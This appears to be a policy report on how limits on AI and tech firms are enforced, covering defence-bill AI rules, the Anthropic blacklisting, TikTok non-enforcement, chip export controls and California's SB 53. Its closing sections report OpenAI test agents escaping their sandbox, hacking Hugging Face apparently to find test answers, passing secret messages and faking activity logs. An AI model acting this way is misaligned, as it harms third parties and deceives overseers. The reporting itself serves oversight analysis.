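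The HALO Act would forbid profiling people based "solely" on protected activities such as protest or worship. The word "solely" could badly weaken the Act, because an analyst could profile a protester by adding another reason, such as someone having broken a window nearby. Slotkin's wording is stricter because it requires a legal basis specific to the individual.

The committee's bill follows the directive closely. It would write the department's review process into law, require that operators be able to intervene, and add criteria for testing. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang notes that it is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The bill would make the department's testing office responsible for checking that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

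The strictest ban in the committee's text covers nuclear launches, where department policy already keeps humans in the decision. The ban would not require the Pentagon to change its current practice, but it could matter under a later secretary who disagreed with that policy. The text is much looser on autonomous weapons and surveillance, where the department has fought to keep its freedom.

Even without an enforcer, converting a directive into a statute would prevent the secretary from repealing the rule alone. A department lawyer asked to approve a weapon would have to interpret an act of Congress, not just an internal policy. A lawyer who stretched the statute in a legal opinion would also face more criticism if the opinion leaked.

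#### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to get the 60 votes it needed to begin debating the committee's version, and by mid-November it had not tried again. Staff of the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise instead.

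If Congress does not enact a bill before January 3, 2027, both versions expire. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some key lawmakers feared the bill would fail for the first time in decades, because of divisions over the war with Iran and over defence spending of more than $1 trillion. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step that would let Congress attach the bill to a temporary funding measure. The negotiators had not yet released a final text, so the public could not tell whether the rules on AI had survived.

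The bill's failure might not hurt the AI provisions much. They largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee when Democrats take control in January. He could put them into the following year's bill, perhaps in a stronger form, though Trump would still have to sign it or Congress override his veto.

In the same negotiations, a group of Democrats wanted to ban spending on offensive operations against Iran. The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* reports that Coons thinks the president's constitutional power to defend the nation makes any limits Congress imposes difficult to enforce. The Pentagon relied on a similar power when it defended the Bergdahl exchange. Its case would be weaker against a rule on how weapons must work, because the Constitution expressly lets Congress make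 rules for the armed forces, and requiring that an operator be able to stop a weapon does not tell the president whom to fight. A ban that stopped the military from using a particular weapon mid-war would be harder to defend.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

While Congress debated, Anthropic tried to set its own limits on the Pentagon's use of its model Claude. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises the company's court filing, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

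The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not choose among lawful missions. Officials said that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, and that the government, as the model's user, was responsible for ensuring that its use was legal. The democratic case for this position is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that a supplier with a veto might later refuse a mission that Congress had approved.

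Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not caught up with the technology. Agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone. He also considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but said his company would not supply a product for either purpose.

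The Pentagon's argument is weaker for weapons than for surveillance. Apart from the general law of war, the limits on autonomous weapons come mainly from Directive 3000.09. A promise to use a model only lawfully is therefore largely a promise to follow rules the department can change. Statutes do restrict surveillance, but the purchases that worried Amodei are mostly legal.

OpenAI compromised in the agreement it announced at the end of February 2026, which allowed all lawful uses but referred to the directive and to surveillance law. OpenAI said this fixed the rules as they stood when it signed, so later policy changes would not loosen them. If a court agreed, a contract could hold the Pentagon to an old directive after the department had replaced it. But to enforce the contract, OpenAI would have to detect a breach on networks it may not be able to see, and then sue a major customer.

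### The blacklisting and the two lawsuits

On March 4, 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Congress created this label mainly to address sabotage and spying, for instance by a supplier under a foreign government's influence. The Pentagon used two statutes, which led to two lawsuits, and each side has won one so far.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation and in August struck it down for violating Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

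The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The statute covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority read "manipulate" broadly to include arranging or controlling how the system works. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse when it was needed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". They held that its motives did not matter because the statute concerned "what Anthropic does".

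Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva quotes her view that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not the kind of risk the statute covers. Her reading fits the statute's purpose better. A saboteur hides what the product will do, whereas Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its limits in advance, and the department could have bought a different model for tasks Claude would refuse. The majority still had a practical point, because a commander can't always predict which requests a model will treat as forbidden.

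The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping some of the statute's procedures, on the ground that following them would not have changed the secretary's decision. Judge Reyes had reasoned similarly about the dismissed inspectors general. Many proposed limits on military AI are procedures, such as a review before fielding or notice to Congress. If courts treat a skipped procedure as harmless whenever the official had already decided, those limits will do little to restrain a determined official. Congress could prevent this by stating that an approval given without the required step has no effect.

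The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their defence work. Civilian agencies can still buy it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges, arguing that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

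### Why a contract is a weak substitute for a statute

Anthropic's restrictions had one advantage over every bill in the table, because a model can refuse to compile profiles of protesters without an inspector to catch the analyst who asks for them. A built-in refusal can work even on a classified network, where no court or journalist can see the request. But users can sometimes trick a model into doing what it should refuse, and it may not refuse a harmless-looking request that is part of a larger surveillance project.

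Anthropic could also sue, which a profiled protester probably could not. It knew exactly what the government had done to it, stood to lose money, and could pay lawyers to fight in two courts at once.

The restrictions failed for the simpler reason that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. If one supplier refuses, the department only has to switch to another model and accept any loss in quality. When several companies sell models of similar ability, the department loses little by switching, and the companies that accept fewer restrictions win the contracts. The blacklisting further discourages refusal, since a supplier now risks losing its sales to defence contractors as well as its own contract with the Pentagon.

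A statute would apply whichever supplier the Pentagon chose. It would also change what "any lawful use" means in the Pentagon's terms. If Slotkin's surveillance ban were law, profiling Americans without an individual legal basis would be unlawful, so a supplier could refuse to help and still comply with those terms. The Pentagon would then find it harder to argue that the refusal made the supplier a risk. Its lawyers might still claim that a particular programme fell outside the ban, but they would have to persuade the company's lawyers too.

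## What happens when the executive stops enforcing a ban on companies: TikTok and AI chips

A company can cite a statute to refuse a government request, but it can also accept the government's assurance that it may ignore a statute, as several of the largest American technology companies did in 2025 over the video app TikTok. The TikTok law had an enforcer and a far higher penalty than any state AI law, but the president did not want to enforce it. Export controls on AI chips, the nearest thing the United States has to a legal limit on computing power, also depend on the executive branch for enforcement.

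### A ban with an $850 billion penalty

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. In April 2024, Congress passed a law to force a sale. The law, printed as a note to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024), bars app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States. The ban took effect on January 19, 2025.

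ByteDance could end the ban through a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app, and a 20% stake counted as control. He also had to determine that the American business would have no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. The president could delay the ban once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place.

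Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which directs her to investigate potential violations and seek penalties for any she finds. The Justice Department's National Security Division handles this work, according to the department's *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025).

The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result of a company's violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a company that served all of them could owe up to

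$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion

That is 850,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. Each company has its own maximum. If 80 million people updated the app through one store, the store's maximum would be $400 billion, while a cloud provider that hosted the whole service might face the full amount. Suppose a company earned $1 billion by serving TikTok. Under the simple deterrence model, it would expect to lose money by breaking the law if its chance of paying the full $850 billion was above about 0.12%. A judge could impose much less, but even at 1% of the maximum, the threshold would be about 12%.

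### Twelve hours offline

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. By then the Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to its successor, and Trump, who was about to take office, had come out against the ban. Even so, on January 19 Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and Oracle and Akamai stopped hosting it.

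The shutdown lasted about 12 hours, according to *The TikTok ban that wasn’t* (Rozenshtein, 2025). Oracle and Akamai restored the service that evening, before Trump took office, apparently because his campaign had informally assured them that he would protect them from liability. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for 25 days.

On his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, and never to penalise anyone for what they did in that time (Federal Register, *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok*, 2025). The attorney general also had to write to each provider that it had not violated the law. The order described attempts by states or private parties to enforce the law as an encroachment on the president's powers.

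Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores even after that order and the first letters that the Justice Department sent them on January 30. Apple wrote back on February 8 and Google on February 10. Attorney General Pam Bondi (2025), in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, told both on February 11 that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period up to April 5. Both companies restored the app two days later.

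Trump suspended enforcement of the TikTok ban and then extended the suspension four times, by 75, 90, 90 and 120 days. Congress had allowed only one delay, which would have ended on April 19, 2025, even if he had met its conditions.

Rozenshtein's *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (2025) lists ten companies that received letters, including Amazon, Microsoft and T-Mobile, but they did not all get the same protection. The Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), a set of letters dated April 5, repeats the permanent waiver for Apple and Google. Akamai, Amazon, Digital Realty, Fastly and Microsoft got only a statement that they had committed no violation. Akamai, one of the first companies to resume serving TikTok, had warned investors in February that there was "no assurance that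 we will not be exposed to liability".

### The sale

In September 2025 Trump approved a plan for a new American company to run TikTok, and declared the plan a qualified divestiture in the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*. The sale went through in January 2026, a year after the ban began. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new company, just under the limit, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026). ByteDance reportedly also still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the new company.

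It is doubtful whether this meets the second condition. The White House argues that the new company controls how the algorithm operates, that an American cloud provider holds user data, and that outside security partners monitor software updates. But Congress ruled out "any cooperation" with ByteDance on operating the algorithm. A licence might meet that requirement if ByteDance handed over the code once and had no further involvement, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the terms.

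The law still had some effect, since ByteDance fought it to the Supreme Court and then gave up most of its American business. Rozenshtein's *The TikTok Ban Withers Away* (February 2025) argued that a sale was highly unlikely because ByteDance had no incentive to negotiate with a president who would never enforce the ban. That prediction was wrong, perhaps because each suspension was temporary and Trump could have let one lapse. The ban gave him something to bargain with, but he decided when the sale had to happen and whether its terms were good enough.

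A separate ban covered TikTok on federal government devices. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) reports that government lawyers concluded in July 2026 that the administration could use the app again, because they no longer considered it "owned" by ByteDance. The article is a commentary that mocks both this reading and the original alarm about the app.

### Why the companies came back

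Most of this fits the view that a limit does not bind without an independent enforcer. The companies left when a penalty seemed possible. They returned without waiting for Congress or a court to change the law, once the people who would control the only enforcer had promised not to seek penalties.

Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for 25 days, even though a public order had told Trump's Justice Department not to act against them. That delay is harder to explain if companies care only about the current president, so they were probably worried about his successor. The government has five years to seek civil penalties, which gives the president who takes office in January 2029 about a year to sue over the earliest violations and two years for the latest. The delay is some evidence that a statute can influence companies even when nobody in power intends to apply it.

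It also suggests that the companies' lawyers had some influence, as Goldsmith's account would predict. But they seem to have used it to get a better waiver, and the companies went ahead once they had it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Lessons Learned From the TikTok Saga*, says he does not know whether the lawyers talked themselves into believing the letters or whether executives overruled them. He had defended the law from the start and expected the companies to obey it.

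The waiver may give the companies little legal protection. Rozenshtein doubts that it binds a later administration. Companies could argue that they reasonably relied on official advice, but courts usually reserve that defence for unsophisticated people who face an unclear law. The companies are better protected in practice. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* suggests that they were betting that no future president would choose to fight them over such a popular app. It also suggests that they may have feared Trump's anger if they refused his offer, which would mean that obeying the statute carried a risk too.

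The suspension also gave the companies a reason to please the president on other matters, because Trump could have resumed enforcement at any time. Only Apple and Google are known to have had a written waiver by April 2025. If a president suspended an AI law with enormous penalties, developers could similarly ignore the statute while attending closely to what the president wanted from them.

### The legal claims in the letters

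In her April letters, Bondi relied on the president's constitutional powers. Trump had determined that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with his national security and foreign affairs duties. Bondi concluded that the law was "properly read not to infringe upon" those powers, and that the companies therefore had not broken it.

Rozenshtein's *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025) points out that the Constitution also gives Congress power over foreign affairs, including the power to regulate foreign trade. Courts sometimes read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem, but only if its wording is ambiguous. The TikTok law states exactly when the president may delay the ban. The most useful precedent for Bondi is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court let the president disregard a law about how passports describe Jerusalem.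 The Court limited that ruling to the president's power to recognise foreign states and their territory, and said it was not questioning Congress's other powers over foreign affairs.

Goldsmith writes in Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* that this may be the broadest claim of executive power he has ever seen. Many hundreds of statutes touch on national security or foreign relations, and Bondi's reasoning would let a president set aside any he disliked. Goldsmith objects mainly to the statement that the companies had done nothing unlawful. A prosecutor who declines to bring a case doesn't change the law, but Bondi was telling companies they could lawfully do what Congress had forbidden. English kings once claimed this power, known as the *dispensing power*, and the Supreme Court denied in 1838 that presidents have it.

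Bondi based the permanent waiver on her authority to settle the government's lawsuits. But the government had not sued Apple or Google, and her letters mention nothing that either company gave in return.

A president could use the same argument against a limit on AI. Officials often describe advanced AI as a matter of national security and of competition with China, so a president could easily claim that a cap on training runs interfered with presidential duties.

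### The case for not enforcing the ban

Executive Functions notes that hardly anyone has seriously defended the letters on legal grounds. The case for a delay is stronger. The ban took effect one day before Trump became president, and he said he needed time to review the intelligence about TikTok and negotiate a solution. Congress had wanted a sale, and an immediate shutdown would have hurt millions of users and many small businesses. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had also asked for more time. A sale did follow, and users kept the app.

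Presidents of both parties have also declined to enforce laws. Obama gave immigrants who had come to the country as children temporary protection from deportation, and he delayed parts of his health care law. Savage reports in *Trump Claims Sweeping Power to Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban Show* that these cases differed from Trump's handling of the TikTok ban. The Obama administration said that it could revoke the protection and did not claim to have made anyone's presence lawful. The law professor Zachary Price told Savage that the delays to the health law had tweaked certain provisions, while Trump was "nuking the whole statute".

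The case for delay is fairly strong for the first three months, since Congress had allowed a delay of up to 90 days, but much weaker for the rest of the year. Several Democrats who disliked the ban offered to help pass a longer extension, but the administration showed no interest. If Trump had accepted, the companies could have carried TikTok lawfully, and he would have had to give Congress a say in how long the delay lasted.

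### Who could sue

Two Supreme Court decisions make it hard to force the government to enforce the ban through a lawsuit. *United States v. Texas* (2023) held that people generally lack standing to demand that the government prosecute somebody else. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts presume that they may not review a decision not to enforce a law. A plaintiff could argue that Congress removed the attorney general's discretion, because the TikTok law orders her to investigate. But the law does not say that private people may sue to make her do so.

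Tony Tan, a California software engineer who owns shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, brought most of the litigation. His suit under the Freedom of Information Act produced the fullest set of Bondi's letters. *Alphabet Investor Sues Company For TikTok Docs* (Perera, 2025) reported that he also sued Alphabet in June 2025 under a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect company records. Alphabet reportedly had about half a dozen relevant documents and refused to release them without a court order. When Tan argued that an executive order is not a law, the company replied that he had cited "no legal authority for this proposition", according to The Contrarian.

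In March 2026 Tan and a shareholder in Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Trump and the attorney general in the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that can hear challenges under the TikTok law. They say the sale was unlawful and hurt them as investors in TikTok's competitors. A former TikTok employee joined them a few weeks later. According to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), he has detailed knowledge of continuing ties between the American business and ByteDance, and is suing under a pseudonym because he fears the Chinese government will retaliate against his family.

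The government replied that shareholders cannot sue over an injury to their company, and that someone else had dismissed the employee. It also argued that the suit came too late, because the law allows only 90 days to challenge a decision made under it. The government counts from September 25, 2025, when Trump approved the plan for the sale, which puts the deadline at December 24. The plaintiffs count from January 22, 2026, when they say he approved the final deal. In July the court left these questions to the judges who will hear the whole case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026) still listed the suit as ongoing in November.

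The 90-day limit is particularly harsh when the government keeps its decisions secret. The Justice Department released Bondi's letters on July 3, 2025. If the limit applied to them, it was already too late to challenge the February letters, and only a few days remained for the April ones. A drafter of an AI law could avoid this problem by having the 90 days begin when the government publishes a decision.

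Congress could also have acted. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, warned the companies of "ruinous liability" in January 2025, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accused Trump of flouting the law in June. But Rozenshtein found that by November Congress had held no hearings on whether the suspensions were lawful.

### AI chips, where officials can waive the limit

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the technical thresholds and reviews applications with other departments. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to buy controlled American goods, and it often refuses those licences. Wilful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The controls make it harder for Chinese developers to get the computing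 power to train the largest models, but they do not limit how large a model anyone may train.

Congress left most of these choices to the department, so an administration can loosen the controls without breaking any law. The administration did so in December 2025, when it agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before that decision. The lobbying is evidence that the controls had bound Nvidia, which could have made a lot of money by selling the chips without permission.

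Congress learned the scale of the approvals almost a year later. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released on November 19, 2026, showed that by May 11 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If all 880,000 chips were as powerful as an H100, together they could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about a month.

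None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The licences therefore show how far officials were willing to loosen the limit, but not how much computing power China gained. *The New York Times* reported that the approved buyers and server assemblers included firms tied to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

#### The Megaspeed investigation

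Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to the *Times*, Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

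The sequence looks bad, but it doesn't prove that anyone protected Nvidia or Megaspeed. Commerce agents must hand a case to the Justice Department to seek criminal charges, so the transfer could have been a step towards a prosecution. The slow response afterwards is harder to defend, because the Commerce Department could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List without waiting for a trial. It did so only on November 23, 2026, about a year after the transfer and less than four weeks after the *Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive to be a Chinese asset. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

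The department also had few people to catch smugglers. In 2024 it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer can visit a data centre and count its chips, but one person can't inspect sites in a dozen countries at once, and the owner can move the chips after the visit.

#### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer could also use restricted chips without importing any, by renting time on them in an overseas data centre. The controls applied to moving chips across a border, and renting moves only data. More inspectors would not have helped, because the practice was generally legal. On November 16, 2026, four years after the controls began, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this loophole. A later administration can weaken or withdraw the rule without asking Congress.

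To enforce the ban, officials will need to know who is using the chips. A cloud provider can see its customer's name and bank account, but the customer may be a shell company in a third country that resells the computing time. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This should help against smuggling, but it does not identify who is renting the chips.

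### What the chip bills would take from the executive

Members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and both parties' House leaders have supported the idea. The most important proposal is the AI OVERWATCH Act. Lau and colleagues report that its updated version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. The Commerce Department could then not approve such sales, however hard companies lobbied. The ban's effect would depend heavily on how the final text defined "most advanced", since the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip.

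The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, is meant to help the Commerce Department detect smuggled chips. It would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require sellers to tell the department if they learned that a chip was not where it should be. Inspectors could then look for missing chips remotely, at least until smugglers learned to fake the location signal.

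Both bills would leave enforcement to the Commerce and Justice Departments. A president who wanted to allow chip sales to China despite a ban could have his attorney general write to Nvidia as Bondi wrote to Apple. His constitutional argument would be no weaker than it was for TikTok, because chip sales are a regular subject of negotiations with China. Nvidia would still take a larger risk than the app stores did, since its executives could face prison under a later president. A pardon would remove that danger for federal crimes already committed, but not for future sales.

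Congress could make such letters less useful by stating that an official's assurance is no defence, and by giving the government ten years instead of five to seek a penalty. It could also let private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, as the False Claims Act does. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that such plaintiffs have standing because the government has assigned them part of its own claim. If a judge had imposed 1% of the maximum TikTok penalty on a company that served every user, a plaintiff's 15% share would have been almost $1.3 billion, and many lawyers would have taken the case. The president would almost certainly object that these suits encroach on his powers, and some judges already think they are unconstitutional.

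### No enforcer, an unwilling one, or too few inspectors

A ban can fail because nobody has the job of enforcing it, because the enforcer doesn't want to, or because the enforcer can't find the violations. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

| Why the ban fails | Example | What a violator can expect | What a legislature could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | The surveillance ban in Slotkin's bill | Trouble only after a leak or a private lawsuit | Name an enforcer; let injured people sue |
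| Unwilling enforcer | The TikTok ban | Safety under this president, some risk under the next | Let people outside the executive sue; extend the time limit |
| Enforcer without capacity | Chip smuggling; errors on food labels | A serious penalty, but a low chance of it | Pay for more inspectors; make violations easier to detect |

The table omits the H200 licences because officials issued them using a power that Congress had given them. Legislators who object to the licences have to withdraw that power.

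Extra inspectors would not have helped enforce the TikTok ban, because anyone with a phone could see that Apple and Google were distributing the app. A private right to sue does little against chip smuggling if private people know even less than the government about where the chips are. A cap on large training runs could fail in either way. The Justice Department might ignore a breach that the developer had announced, or it might be willing to prosecute but never learn of the run.

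Unwillingness to enforce a law can also be mistaken for a lack of capacity, since an agency that does not want to pursue a case can claim it lacks staff. Megaspeed is hard to classify. The agents had enough capacity to investigate for months, so a staff shortage does not fully explain the delay, but a complex smuggling case can take prosecutors years. Democrats have promised to investigate the administration's dealings with Nvidia once they control Congress in January. If the files show that prosecutors kept gathering evidence after the transfer, the delay was probably ordinary slowness. If they show that work stopped soon after Nvidia's lawyers called, and nobody recorded a legal reason, the delay would look much more like unwillingness.

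## What reporting laws have achieved with AI developers

Reporting costs developers less than obeying a ban, but the first American reporting duty for large AI models lasted less than 15 months. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry and makes wilful refusal a crime.

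The White House announced in January 2024 that the department had begun to use this power. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The reports were confidential, so the public learned little about what companies had sent or what officials did with it. A later president could use the 1950 law again. The state reporting laws still use the order's threshold.

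Trump could revoke the federal reporting requirement on his own because Biden had created it by executive order. California's reporting law, SB 53, is a statute, so a new governor can't revoke it.

### The first months of SB 53

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the best-known American developers already published much of what it required. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all had voluntary safety frameworks, and Anthropic had added a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, acknowledges on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* that major developers already published frameworks, but justifies the law on the grounds that their reporting was inconsistent. The existence of the frameworks is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 binds anyone.

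The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine leading AI companies on their safety practices, not on their compliance with SB 53. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute's latest index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came near certain danger levels. SB 53 allows a developer to make such changes if it publishes the revised framework and a justification. The changes are consistent with companies promising less because the law punishes broken promises, but competition gives them the same incentive, and the index can't separate the two causes.

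In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the SB 53 clause that requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The group said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the company had complied with the law. OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written itself, much as the Pentagon does with its weapons directive. Only the attorney general could have asked a court to interpret the rule differently.

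It is harder to see what the state is doing under the regime. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. She asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether any reports had come in. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents, but did not answer yes or no. He also said that the office "can receive" developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Two quarters had ended by then, but he did not say whether any summaries had arrived.

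Snow added that his office had briefed developers on their reporting duties after that summer's incidents, more than six months after the law took effect, and was still drawing up procedures for handling reports. Outsiders can't check the reports his office holds, because they are confidential and go to legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

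In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, and it thought it had cut them off from the internet. The tests used *agents*, programs in which a model pursues a task with little human direction. The agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

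About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets. It detected and shut down the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days later.

Most of what the public knows came out in stages:

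| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken into its systems | The company had caught the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The agents were its own | It had traced the attack to its test |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests | It had searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
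| Late August | OpenAI and outside researchers | How the agents had behaved | OpenAI published a report and gave the researchers limited access |
| November 16 | California's attorney general | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | His office had investigated OpenAI |

SB 53 did not compel any of these disclosures. Snow told the hearing that the state learned of the incidents from companies' voluntary statements. California law requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED found no similar requirement for a company whose AI does the hacking.

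Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity by its agents in May, and that Reuters later linked them to the hijacking of a German website that month. Nobody outside OpenAI could have acted on these earlier signs of trouble unless the company shared them, and SB 53 apparently didn't require it to.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

Snow said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is clearly right for three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, because those three require actual harm. Nobody has suggested that the attack killed or injured anyone, or did catastrophic damage.

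The fourth kind, deception that gets around a developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, is harder to rule out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. KQED treats OpenAI's test as exempt for that reason, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether its models would deceive the company.

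OpenAI could reasonably argue in its defence that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to mislead their developer, and that breaking into one company does not show a materially higher risk of mass death. It has not taken a public position, and its representative told the hearing that he could not give a "categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished its investigation.

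Officials do not seem to have considered the fourth kind carefully. Snow and Bauer-Kahan discussed deaths, injuries and billion-dollar damage. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly's briefing paper for the hearing, omits deception from its summary of what developers must report. Snow also gave his answer about two weeks before METR published its findings on the faked logs. The office kept its position in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

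Even a broader definition would have added little in this case. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery, so if OpenAI had identified its own agents on July 20, it would have had until August 4 to report. By then the attack would have been public for two weeks, whereas the report would have been confidential. A shorter deadline could not have warned Hugging Face either, because no deadline starts until the developer notices what its models are doing. A broader definition would be much more useful for incidents that victims don't detect and companies don't announce.

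In August, OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal covered only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not one in which agents took over critical parts of OpenAI's own systems, which the attorney general says also happened. Governor Newsom went further in September and asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

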